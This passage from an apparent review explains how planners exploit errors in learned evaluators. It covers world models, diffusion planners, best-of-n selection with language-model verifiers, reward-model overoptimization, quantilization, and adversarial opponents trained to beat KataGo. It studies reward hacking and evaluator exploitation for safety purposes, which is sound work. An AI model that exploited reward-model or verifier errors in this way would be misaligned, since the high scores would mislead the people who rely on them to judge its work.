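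The table gives success rates on 50 problems per task, with replanning. Differences of around ten points may be chance.

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After online world modeling | After adversarial world modeling | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

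Agrawal and colleagues conclude that covering more of the plan space is not enough and that the evaluator has to be smoother. On PointMaze, success rose by 20 points with online world modeling, but the gap between the model and the simulator did not shrink. Adversarial training did reduce that gap. On PushT, they mapped the predicted cost over a flat slice of the plan space. Adversarial training removed many local minima and widened the basin around the expert's plan, while online world modeling hardly changed the map.

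This makes sense if a model has many errors. Retraining on the planner's own plans corrects the model at those plans, but the next search follows a new slope and may end at another error. A smoother evaluator has smaller errors around all of the recorded plans at once. Suppose that the predicted and true costs of a recorded plan differ by at most *e*. If the predicted cost changes by at most *K* per unit of distance between plans, and the true cost by at most *L*, then the gap of a plan at distance *d* from the recorded one is at most

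*e* + (*K* + *L*)*d*.

Adversarial training lowers *K*. But far from the data, *d* is large and the bound allows almost any error, so plans there can still exploit a smooth evaluator.

The true cost is not smooth everywhere either. A small change in an action can decide whether a ball clears the end of a wall, and a model trained to ignore small differences will get such cases wrong. When Agrawal and colleagues varied the size of the changes on Wall, large changes to the visual state could lower success considerably.

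The comparison between the remedies is also uneven. On PushT, online world modeling used 6,000 new trajectories and adversarial training used about 20,000 altered ones. On PointMaze, the numbers were 500 and 2,000. They were equal only on Wall, at 1,920, but adversarial training went through its trajectories twice.

Agrawal and colleagues used the released Wall data, in which Tian and colleagues later found positions recorded at the wrong scale. Retraining on new trajectories would fix that error only if the new positions had the right scale, and Agrawal and colleagues don't discuss whether they did. It is therefore too early to say that coverage doesn't matter.

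### Why CEM had almost no gap on PointMaze

Agrawal and colleagues found almost no gap for CEM on PointMaze. Tian and colleagues found that CEM often replaces working plans with failing ones, but on PointMaze they also found an adversarial rate of 0% with DINO-WM. The two studies therefore agree on the one task where they can be compared. Neither PointMaze result extends to Wall.

Even on PointMaze, the scores do not always rank the candidates correctly. Zhang and Li show two plans from the last round of one CEM search. The best-scored plan, with a predicted distance to the goal of 0.614, missed the goal, while the other, with a predicted distance of 0.627, reached it. Tian and colleagues carried out the mean of CEM's final distribution rather than its best-scored sample, and averaging may cancel some errors of this size.

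The PointMaze results also show that overvalued plans can exist even when a proposer rarely finds them. The gradient planner's growing gap shows that DINO-WM overvalues some plans on this task. CEM searched the same plan space but seldom ended at one of them, so the number of dimensions cannot explain the difference between the two planners.

### Optimizing the states as well as the actions

Gradient descent also has trouble with long plans, because an early action affects the cost through every later prediction. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a linear system in which part of the state grows by a factor λ at each step. If the actions can influence that part, then as the number of steps *T* increases, the maximum curvature of the cost grows at least as fast as λ^(2(*T* − 1)). For λ = 1.1 and *T* = 50, this factor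 is about 11,000, so the planner has to take correspondingly small gradient steps.

A standard way around this is to let the planner choose the intermediate states as well as the actions. The first state is the current one, the last is the goal, and the planner minimizes the mismatch between each state and the model's prediction of it:

Σ ‖*F*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *s*ₜ₊₁‖²,

where *F* is the world model. In the linear system, the curvature now stays below a constant that does not depend on *T*.

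The planner can now lower the mismatch by altering a state instead of finding a suitable action. Psenka and colleagues show states far from the goal where a tiny change can make the model predict that doing nothing will reach the goal in one step.

Of the planning results, this one is closest to an adversarial image, because it starts from an ordinary input and changes it slightly. A state in DINO-WM has about 75,000 numbers, compared with ten for a block of actions on PushT, so many small changes can add up, as they did in Goodfellow and colleagues' digit images. Dimension probably contributes through the slope of the trained network, which is a different mechanism from concentration of measure.

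Psenka and colleagues therefore asked whether a planner could avoid the slope with respect to the states. They prove that no differentiable loss over states and actions can both ignore this slope and have exactly the feasible plans as its minima, whatever the world model. A plan is feasible if each of its states matches the model's prediction. A two-step plan is enough for their proof. The start *s*₀ and the goal are fixed, and the planner chooses the middle state *s*₁ and the actions *a*₀ and *a*₁.

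1. The loss depends on the model only through its two predictions, *F*(*s*₀, *a*₀) and *F*(*s*₁, *a*₁).
2. Two models can agree on both predictions but have different slopes at *s*₁. If the loss ignores that slope, it must change with *s*₁ in the same way for both models. By the chain rule, this is possible only if the loss does not depend on the second prediction at all.
3. Now take two models that agree about the first step but not the second. In one, the bridge leads to the customer and the underpass does not, and in the other it is the reverse. A loss that does not depend on the second prediction has the same minima for both models, although their feasible plans differ.

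The theorem does not cover CEM, which does not use gradients. It also does not imply that planners must end in exploitable plans. Since a plan counts as feasible if it agrees with the model, even a loss that fully meets the first condition can lead to a plan that fails in reality.

GRASP, the planner that Psenka and colleagues propose, gives up exact feasibility. When it computes gradients, it treats the state that goes into each prediction as a constant, so it can no longer exploit tiny changes to that state. This alone would leave the plan close to wherever the current actions lead, so GRASP also pulls every prediction towards the goal and adds random noise to the states. Occasionally, it takes ordinary gradient steps on the actions, running the whole plan through the model.

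On PushT with 40-step plans, ignoring the state slope raised the success rate from 46.6% to 59.0%. Without the ordinary gradient steps, the success rate was 1.6%. With 80-step plans, GRASP solved 10.4% of the problems, ordinary gradient descent 6.4% and CEM 2.8%.

All these figures count a plan as a success if it works in the learned world model, even if it works only by fooling the model. They show that GRASP is better at finding plans that the model predicts will work, but not whether it picks fewer plans that fool the model. By the same measure, ordinary gradient descent solved 92% to 95% of the PointMaze problems, but in Agrawal and colleagues' tests it solved 68% in the simulator, even with replanning. The set-ups differ, but a gap between the model and the simulator would produce a difference in this direction.

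### Penalizing unfamiliar plans

Boney and colleagues left the world model alone and penalized plans that look unlike past experience. They trained a denoising autoencoder, a network that removes noise from its input, on short windows of recorded states and actions. For a window *x* and noise with standard deviation σ, the ideal denoiser *g* satisfies

*g*(*x*) − *x* = σ² ∇ log *p*(*x*),

where *p* is the density of the noisy data. The correction therefore points towards more familiar windows. The planner maximizes the predicted reward minus α‖*g*(*x*) − *x*‖², summed over the windows of the plan, and a larger α keeps it closer to the data.

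The first test was a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. The planner had to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles an hour, using a model trained on about 500,000 steps of operation under conventional controllers. Without the penalty, gradient descent produced abrupt valve movements that broke the pressure limit in the simulator, although the model had predicted a good result. With the penalty, the plan reached the target in about ten hours, much faster than the conventional controllers. So a planner can stay near the data and still outperform the controllers that produced it.

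They compared planners on half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, using models trained for 300 episodes. Gradient descent without the penalty failed completely, even though each model was an ensemble of networks, a common safeguard against model error. With the penalty, its average return was 12,796. CEM scored 10,955 without the penalty and 12,967 with it, a difference smaller than either figure's standard deviation.

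Boney and colleagues say the problem is worst in high-dimensional control spaces. Gradient descent exploited the model in half-cheetah, where each action has six numbers, but not in Cartpole, where each action has one. However, the learned model of Cartpole was also much better. In Pusher, a robot-arm task with seven numbers per action, planning with the penalty did about as well as the standard method without it. So the number of dimensions does not predict where the penalty helps.

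Replanning made exploitation worse in half-cheetah. Each search continued from the previous plan, so the optimizer spent longer on each action. A planner that draws a fresh starting plan each time avoids this, though it may need more steps to find a good plan.

The penalty's main drawback appeared when the planner also had to collect its own training data. The planner learned to run within a few episodes but stopped improving after about ten, and it never matched what the standard method achieved after 300. The penalty discourages any unfamiliar plan, including plans that would have produced useful training data. Adding random noise to the actions improved the long-run results, which suggests that too little exploration was at least part of the problem.

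The denoiser is itself a learned network that the planner could exploit. Boney and colleagues argue that this will not happen, because a denoiser learns the slope of the log density directly. But their experiments used the simpler squared penalty, which is also zero wherever that slope is zero. The slope can be zero halfway between two equally common ways of driving around an obstacle, even though no recorded plan drives straight at the obstacle. The penalty would then be low for a plan that hits it.

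### Generating plans from recorded trajectories

*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) built the preference for familiar plans into the proposer. Its planner, Diffuser, is a diffusion model that represents a plan as a table, with one column for the state and action at each moment. In training, the network learns to predict noise that has been added to recorded trajectories. To propose a plan, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, filling in all the moments together.

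Without any score, this proposer imitates the records. Its base rate of overvaluation is the rate among plans that resemble those records, which should be low if the records are accurate and the evaluator learned from them too.

The proposer can still produce new plans. Each denoising step adjusts each part of a plan based only on nearby moments, so Diffuser can join familiar pieces in new ways. After training only on straight trajectories, it generated V-shaped ones. A robot that learned from couriers' routes could likewise join the first half of one route to the second half of another. But a plan made of familiar pieces can still be bad, as CEM's adversarial plans on Cube showed.

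To prefer plans with high rewards, Janner and colleagues train a second network *J* that predicts a trajectory's total reward. At each denoising step, they shift the plan along the slope of *J*, multiplied by a guidance scale α. Ideally, this samples plans with a probability proportional to

*p*(plan) · exp(α · *J*(plan)),

where *p* is the distribution learned from the data. At α = 0 the proposer only imitates. As α grows, the score matters more and resemblance to the data matters less.

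### Turning up the guidance

Suppose a generator trained on the couriers' routes proposes the locked underpass one millionth as often as the bridge. The evaluator predicts 22 minutes for the underpass and 31 for the bridge. Suppose the generator also proposes a new shortcut, as rarely as the underpass, and the evaluator correctly predicts 25 minutes for it. If *J* is minus the predicted time in minutes, the formula gives the following ratios.

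| Guidance scale α | Underpass plans per bridge plan | Shortcut plans per bridge plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 66 | 0.16 |
| 3 | about 530,000 | 66 |

Guidance strong enough to make the shortcut common makes the underpass far more common. The generator cannot distinguish a good unfamiliar plan from an overvalued one, because both are rare in the data and both score well. With weak guidance, the robot keeps to the bridge and takes neither the shortcut nor the underpass.

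A planner can instead draw plans without guidance and then rank them by score. If a plan has probability *q* under the generator, the chance that it appears among *n* independent samples is at most *nq*, however high its score. With 100 samples, the underpass and the shortcut each appear less than once in 10,000 searches. Ranking therefore limits how far the score can move the planner away from the data, whereas guidance with the factor exp(α · *J*) does not.

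*Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) cites several recent studies in which unguided sampling followed by ranking can outperform guided sampling. But it also points out that ranking relies on a single learned score both to find valuable plans and to reject those that cannot be carried out. Diffuser generates states and actions together, so nothing guarantees that the actions produce the states. A plan may earn a high score for including a state beyond a locked gate, even though its actions cannot reach that state. Like the round-trip check, the paper's method adds a second score, learned from the same recorded data, that measures whether the states and actions fit together.

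Real guidance can also miss the ideal distribution in the formula. Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, identify inaccurate guidance as the main cause of infeasible plans from diffusion planners. Their lower bound on the guidance error shows that this error can push plans away from the region the data occupy. To correct this without retraining the generator, they project each guided plan onto a flat subspace fitted to recorded trajectories. The projection removes changes in directions that the data lack, but it cannot remove errors within the subspace. The remedies that Melamed and colleagues tested on classifiers had the same limitation.

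Other methods avoid following the gradient of a separate score during denoising. *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (2025) describes classifier-free guidance, in which the generator receives the desired reward as an extra input. *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead learns which starting noise leads to valuable plans, and penalizes moving away from the recorded behavior. The penalty again has to balance the value of plans against their similarity to that behavior.

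Researchers could measure this balance directly with Tian and colleagues' test. They would raise the guidance scale in steps, carry out the plan at each setting, and count the problems solved at a low setting but failed at a high one. It is unclear whether anyone has done this.

Staying near the data also fails when the data are misleading. If couriers often used the underpass while the gate was open, a generator trained on their routes will propose the underpass without any guidance, and the evaluator will still rank it above the bridge.

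## Language models that propose and learned verifiers that choose

A language model is also a proposer that learned from records, mostly human text. Given a mathematics problem, it writes a solution step by step, and the solution usually reads coherently even when the answer is wrong. A second model, called a verifier or a reward model, scores several solutions, and the planner keeps the one with the highest score. The written solution is the plan, the verifier is the evaluator, and the plan space contains every text the language model could in principle write. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) puts the number of possible sequences of tokens, which are words or parts of words, at more than 10²⁰⁰⁰.

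Nearly all of these texts are gibberish that a language model would almost never produce. How much protection this gives depends on how strongly the planner selects.

### How far best-of-n can reach

The simplest method is *best-of-n*, in which the planner draws *n* complete plans and keeps the one with the highest score, so the limit on unguided sampling followed by ranking applies. If each drawn plan has probability ε of being overvalued, the planner picks an overvalued plan with probability at most *n*ε, or exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ if such plans always outscore the rest. For ε of one in a million, the second formula gives 0.1% at *n* = 1,000 and 63% at *n* = 1,000,000. Best-of-n can multiply the probability the proposer gives a plan by at most *n*, whatever the length of the plans or the size of the plan space.

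The limit is useful only when overvalued plans are rare. On a hard mathematics problem, half of a language model's solutions may be wrong but plausible. If the verifier overvalues them all, *n*ε reaches 1 at *n* = 2, and the outcome depends entirely on how the verifier ranks the candidates.

### Choosing at every step

Many planners choose among candidates at each step instead of among finished plans. Suppose a planner writes a ten-step plan by drawing four candidates for each step and keeping the one with the highest score. A step to which the proposer gives probability *p* appears among the four with probability at most 4*p*. Over ten steps, the planner can therefore make a plan up to 4¹⁰ (1,048,576) times as likely as it would be from the proposer alone. Drawing four complete plans and keeping the best also requires 40 steps, but it can make a plan at most four times as likely.

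The table shows how much of this factor the planner achieves for one bad plan if the evaluator always prefers that plan's next step.

| Probability of each of the bad plan's steps | Probability of the whole plan | Chance of picking it: best of 4 complete plans | Chance of picking it: best of 4 at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 52% |
| 25% | about 1 in a million | about 4 in a million | 2.2% |
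| 1% | 10⁻²⁰ | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The factor comes close to a million only in the last row, where the plan is still far too rare to matter. Stepwise selection is dangerous when an adversarial plan consists of individually ordinary steps, like the plans that CEM found on Cube. If a plan depends on a single step that the proposer writes once in a million times, choosing the best of four raises the chance of that step to at most four in a million.

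Each choice multiplies the limit again, but a longer plan doesn't by itself raise the limit if the planner still makes only one choice. This effect of length comes from repeated selection, not from the distance between plans.

The timing of the choice also matters for an agent that acts while it plans. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) points out that such an agent's actions change its environment in ways it can't always undo to try a better plan.

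### Verifier-guided search in mathematics

Stepwise selection is also harder for the evaluator, which has to judge unfinished plans. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) tested how well verifiers do this. The experiments used two language models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, both small by current standards, and two datasets, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (competition problems in five levels of difficulty).

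Their search keeps several partial solutions, called paths, in parallel.

1. The language model writes *K* candidate first steps.
2. The verifier scores them, and the search keeps the best *b*.
3. The language model continues each kept path in *K*/*b* different ways, which again gives *K* candidates.
4. The search repeats steps 2 and 3 until all the kept paths are complete.

One kind of verifier, an outcome value model, estimates the probability that a partial solution will lead to the correct answer. The other kind, a process reward model, predicts whether each step is correct. In the main comparison, *K* was always eight times *b*.

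Yu and colleagues compared the *b* complete solutions from the search with the same number written independently by repeated sampling. They measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one of the solutions is correct. With a single solution, the search did better, and on GSM8K the process reward model raised coverage by more than 20 percentage points. But by the time each method had produced 16 solutions, repeated sampling had overtaken it, and at 32 the search was about 5 points behind. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook the search with the outcome value model at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

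The gap was larger on harder problems. To test on unfamiliar problems, Yu and colleagues trained without one difficulty level of MATH and then tested on that level. The table gives the coverage of the search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath.

| MATH problems | Outcome value model, 1 solution | Outcome value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
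|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, left out of training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Unfamiliarity made a clear difference with the outcome value model, but it widened the deficit with the process reward model by only one to two points. Yu and colleagues suspect that noisy training labels made the process reward model worse in general.

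To find the cause, they examined problems that the search with the outcome value model had failed to solve, with *b* = 8 and *K* = 64. They called a partial solution valid if the language model reached the correct answer from it in at least one of four attempts on GSM8K, or one of 16 on MATH. In 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and the dataset, the language model had written valid paths and the verifier had discarded all of them. In the rest, the language model had written no valid path at some step. The validity labels are approximate, because a flawed path can reach the right answer by luck and a sound one can fail on every attempt.

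Coverage favors independent sampling in one respect, because the 32 paths from a search may all descend from a few early steps, while independent solutions can fail in different ways. Coverage also doesn't show which solution the planner would pick. Someone still has to recognize the correct one among 32 independent solutions, unless a program can check it, as it can for a formal proof.

### Misranking and exploitation

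These failures show that the verifiers rank solutions badly, but not that the search exploits their errors. If only one of 64 candidates is valid, a verifier that keeps eight will often drop it through ordinary error. In Yu and colleagues' data, verifier failures were indeed most common where few candidates were valid.

Misranking is ordinary when solutions with higher scores are still more likely to be right. The planner sometimes picks a wrong solution, but drawing more candidates doesn't hurt. Under exploitation, solutions with very high scores are more likely to be wrong than those with moderately high scores, so a larger search produces worse plans. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines this second case as reward hacking, which occurs when stronger selection past some threshold lowers the true reward while the score keeps rising.

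The same planner can get either result, depending on how much the scores of wrong solutions vary. Suppose half of the proposer's solutions are correct and the planner picks the highest-scoring solution it draws. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 1 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones. As the planner draws more solutions, its pick is correct more often, approaching 100%. If the standard deviation for wrong solutions is 1.5 instead, the pick is correct 50% of the time with one draw and about 64% with five, but about 45% with 100 and 22% with 1,000. Accuracy falls because the very highest scores now belong almost entirely to wrong solutions, although correct ones still score higher on average.

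*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyzes this competition with extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima. It derives conditions under which drawing more samples steadily improves results and conditions under which it leads to reward hacking. Both outcomes occur in its experiments, on different datasets, so performance does not always decline.

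Yu and colleagues' results contain hints of exploitation. When they kept eight paths and raised only the number of candidates, coverage did not improve and sometimes fell. They also tried choosing paths at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of keeping the top-ranked ones. At the most random setting, a candidate scored 1 was only about 10% likelier to be chosen than one scored 0. Yet this near-random choice kept at least one valid path more often than ranking did, by 1.6 percentage points on GSM8K and by 11.2 on both unfamiliar sets. One explanation is that the eight highest-scoring candidates often shared the same mistake.

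### Over-optimized reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured exploitation much more closely in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their language models answered written instructions, and the evaluators were reward models that predict which of two answers people would prefer. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true value. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these pairs. The planner then chose answers by a small model's score.

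As *n* grew, the true value of the chosen answers first rose and then fell. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence between the planner's choices and the proposer's draws. This is the average, over the answers the planner chooses, of the logarithm of how much likelier selection has made them. Selection makes an answer better than a fraction *u* of the proposer's answers *nu*ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, and for the best of *n* draws ln *u* averages −1/*n*. The divergence of best-of-n is therefore

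KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

With *d* for the square root of this divergence, the true value of the chosen answer, relative to an average draw, follows

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The value peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting point at twice that distance. Suppose the peak lies at *d* = 2. The planner reaches it with about 150 draws, but it would take about 24 million draws to lose the entire gain, because divergence grows so slowly with *n*. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

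Ordinary noise cannot produce this curve. If true values and errors are independent and both normally distributed, the expected true value rises with the score at a constant rate,

Var(*V*)/(Var(*V*) + Var(error)),

where *V* is the true value. The optimizer's curse still makes the top score too optimistic, but choosing a higher score always helps on average. Since the true value fell, the errors must have had a different structure. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike those in the training data. For instance, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better from data in which this is true, and then also prefer answers that are far too long.

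Larger reward models and those trained on more comparisons led to substantially better answers and less decline. Increasing the proposer from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters barely changed either the divergence at the peak or the gap between score and true value. The set of possible answers stayed the same throughout, so its dimension cannot explain why some reward models stayed reliable for longer than others.

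The true value here is itself the output of a model. The small reward models may share that model's errors, and the experiment cannot detect when that model's scores differ from what people want. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of training data but did not find an explicit law for its effect.

Later work found the same pattern on GSM8K, where the planner's final pick can be marked right or wrong. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as *n* increased. The paper's remedy is pessimism, a principle from reinforcement learning under which a planner lowers the scores of options it knows little about. With this change, accuracy kept improving as *n* increased. However, too much pessimism also rejects answers that are slightly unusual but better.

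The same thing happens with robot actions. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that increasing *n* helped when the verifier was perfect but could increase safety violations when the researchers added errors to it. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that real verifiers are often imperfect in ordinary ways, as when unit tests miss unusual cases. How much best-of-*n* loses with an imperfect verifier depends on the proposer's coverage as well as the verifier's accuracy.

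### When a limit on divergence fails

Developers also use reward models to train the language model, so that it writes high-scoring answers without a selection step. To keep the language model from exploiting the reward model, they usually penalize the trained model's KL divergence from the original. Kwa and colleagues asked when this penalty is enough to prevent exploitation.

The score is *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value and *X* is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding *x* eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−*tx*) for every positive *t*, and *light-tailed* otherwise. Normal distributions are light-tailed, while many distributions of wealth and financial returns are heavy-tailed.

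If the scores of the original model's answers are heavy-tailed, another model can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with a divergence from the original arbitrarily close to zero. The proof constructs this model by raising the probability of an answer scoring above *t* to *c*/*t*, which adds at least about *c* to the average score. As *t* grows, the new model gives such answers less often, so its divergence can shrink. The table gives the divergence for *c* = 10.

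| Threshold *t* | New chance of exceeding *t* | Divergence if the old chance was *t*⁻³ (heavy tail) | Divergence if the old chance was e^(−*t*) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the second row, the heavy-tailed case raises the total probability of some answers from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. That makes them a billion times as likely, but the divergence is only 0.02 because it averages over all answers, and 99.9% of them have hardly changed. If the high scores come from errors, the average true value is no better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although they prove only that optimization gains nothing. The result is a disaster only if the answers with large errors are also bad.

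Best-of-n cannot do this with a small *n*, because its limit applies to every answer separately. With very large *n*, selection also fails if the errors in the scores have heavy enough tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of answers scoring above a threshold falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the independent errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper bound, that average grows without limit.

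The paper tests two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts by the language model Llama 7B-chat. Its scores for random tokens were harder to classify. A search using the reward model's gradient found a token sequence that scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for Llama's ordinary output. Llama would write this sequence with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸², so no feasible number of samples would include it. If Llama were changed to write it 1% of the time, its divergence from the original model would be 13.35, as much as best-of-n with 1.7 million draws, but its average score would rise by only about 0.02.

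The search covered a tiny part of the space, so the tails may be heavier elsewhere. The theorem also doesn't apply to bounded scores. A verifier that outputs a probability, like the outcome value model in mathematics, cannot score any answer above 1.

Light-tailed errors are not enough to make strong selection safe, as the decline Gao and colleagues found suggests. Kwa and colleagues attribute that decline to errors that depend on true value. In their example, true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on mediocre plans, whose values lie between −1 and 1, and scores all other plans exactly. The errors have light tails and average zero at every true value, but very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre plans, so stronger selection eventually stops finding excellent ones.

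### Quantilization

A KL penalty limits the average change in probabilities, so it can still allow a very large change in the probability of a rare plan. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that limits the change for every plan. Her *quantilizer* ranks the plans from a base distribution by score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, suggests a base distribution that weights actions by how likely a person is to take them.

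A quantilizer that picks at random from the top-scoring tenth of the base distribution makes each plan at most ten times as likely as it was under that distribution. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times the base distribution's, for any kind of harm whose amount is never negative, including kinds that nobody thought to measure. Best-of-10 has the same limit, but its pick outranks 91% of the base distribution on average, while the quantilizer's outranks 95%. No rule with that limit can achieve a higher average rank, because the quantilizer gives the best-scored plans all the extra probability that the limit allows.

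*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out when the guarantee helps. Suppose the evaluator never overestimates how long the couriers' routes take, and on average they take one minute longer than predicted. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth will choose routes that take on average at most ten minutes longer than predicted. But if the evaluator can also overestimate, a small average error proves little. Half the routes could take an hour longer than predicted and the rest an hour less. The average error would then be zero, but the top tenth could consist entirely of routes that take an hour longer than predicted. Carey proves that in such cases pure imitation, or sometimes pure optimization, has the better guarantee.

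Carey also tried quantilization on three simple control tasks and games with a deliberately wrong reward. It beat an agent trained to maximize that reward on all three, but it did substantially better than plain imitation of human players on only one, with *q* = 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two. We can't infer much about language models from tasks this small.

The guarantee also weakens when an agent quantilizes repeatedly. If it picks from the top tenth at each of ten steps, it can make a plan up to 10¹⁰ times as likely, for the same reason that stepwise best-of-4 reaches a factor of a million. MIRI's announcement lists poor behavior in repeated games as a known problem. Quantilizing over complete plans keeps the limit at a factor of ten, but the agent must write about ten complete plans for each one it carries out, or about a million if *q* is one in a million.

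The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its generative model to the extent that it is more powerful. As with guidance, a quantilizer strict enough to find the robot's rare shortcut regularly will also pick the equally rare underpass. One can reply that quantilization was meant to be safer than unrestricted optimization, and it may be, even if plain imitation is safer still. This defense is strongest when the task needs only mild selection and the base distribution is already safe. If 5% of the base distribution's plans are disastrous, the guarantee for a quantilizer that samples from the top tenth still allows half of its chosen plans to be disastrous.

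## Go programs and opponents trained to beat them

In the board game Go, a program can play only legal moves, whereas a language model can propose gibberish, though it rarely does. The best Go programs also beat the best human players in ordinary games, and they can correct many misjudgments by searching thousands of continuations before each move. If structure can protect a plan evaluator from exploitation, a Go program should be well protected.

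In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Most research on attacks against Go programs uses KataGo, the strongest publicly available program.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network has two outputs that matter during play, which people often call the policy network and the value network. The policy network gives each possible next move a probability, and the value network estimates the chance of winning from a position. A plan here is a line of play, meaning a sequence of moves by both sides, and the plan space contains every legal line. The policy network and a tree search together act as the proposer, and the value network is the evaluator.

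The search builds a tree of possible continuations, and each *visit* adds one position to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out the rule. Starting from the current position, the search repeatedly follows the move *c* with the highest value of

*Q*(*c*) + α · *P*(*c*) · √*N* / (1 + *n*(*c*)),

until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. *Q*(*c*) is the average estimated win rate over the positions already searched after *c*, and *P*(*c*) is the policy network's probability for *c*. *N* counts the positions searched so far from this point, *n*(*c*) counts those that begin with *c*, and α is a constant. At the other side's turns, the search subtracts the second term instead of adding it and follows the move with the lowest result. When the visits run out, KataGo generally plays the move it has visited most.

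The second term makes the search explore moves it has rarely tried, but slowly if the policy network gives them a low probability. With α = 1, an untried move with a probability of 0.001 gets a bonus of 0.01 after 100 visits to the position and a bonus of 0.2 only after 40,000.

KataGo's search applies the exact rules of the game, so it never mispredicts the board that follows a move, whereas a learned world model can. If the value network misjudges a position but correctly judges the positions a few moves later, the average *Q* moves towards the correct value. Averaging does not remove an error that the network makes on all of those positions.

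### Self-play as a proposer

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its policy network learns to match the moves that the search selects, and its value network learns to predict who wins. Self-play therefore trains the proposer of moves together with the evaluator of positions. When one side steers into a position that the value network overrates and then loses, the game becomes training data and the estimate falls.

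Wang and colleagues therefore expected self-play to have found and removed the exploits that are easy to discover. Idealized versions of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But self-play corrects errors only in positions that come up during training. Suppose the delivery robot retrained its evaluator after every trip. If it tried the underpass once, it would run into the locked gate, and retraining would correct the prediction of 22 minutes. If its proposer never suggested the underpass, the prediction would stay the same.

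### Training an opponent against a frozen program

Wang and colleagues looked for errors that self-play had missed by freezing a copy of KataGo and training a second network to beat it, a method they call victim-play. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights.

1. The new network started from random weights and played game after game against the frozen copy.
2. It chose its moves with a tree search of its own. At KataGo's turns, this search sampled moves from KataGo's policy network, so it explored the replies KataGo was likely to make.
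3. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers replaced the frozen copy with a later version or gave that copy more search.

Training the first opponent took about 20 days of computing on a single graphics processor (GPU), or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by luring KataGo into passing its turn while behind on points. A game ends when both players pass, so the opponent could then pass and win. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, this opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games.

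Training a second opponent, this time against the patched program, took about 2,200 GPU-days, 14% of what KataGo's training took. This opponent also beat KataGo without the patch, as the table shows. It used only 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the opponent | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
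| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

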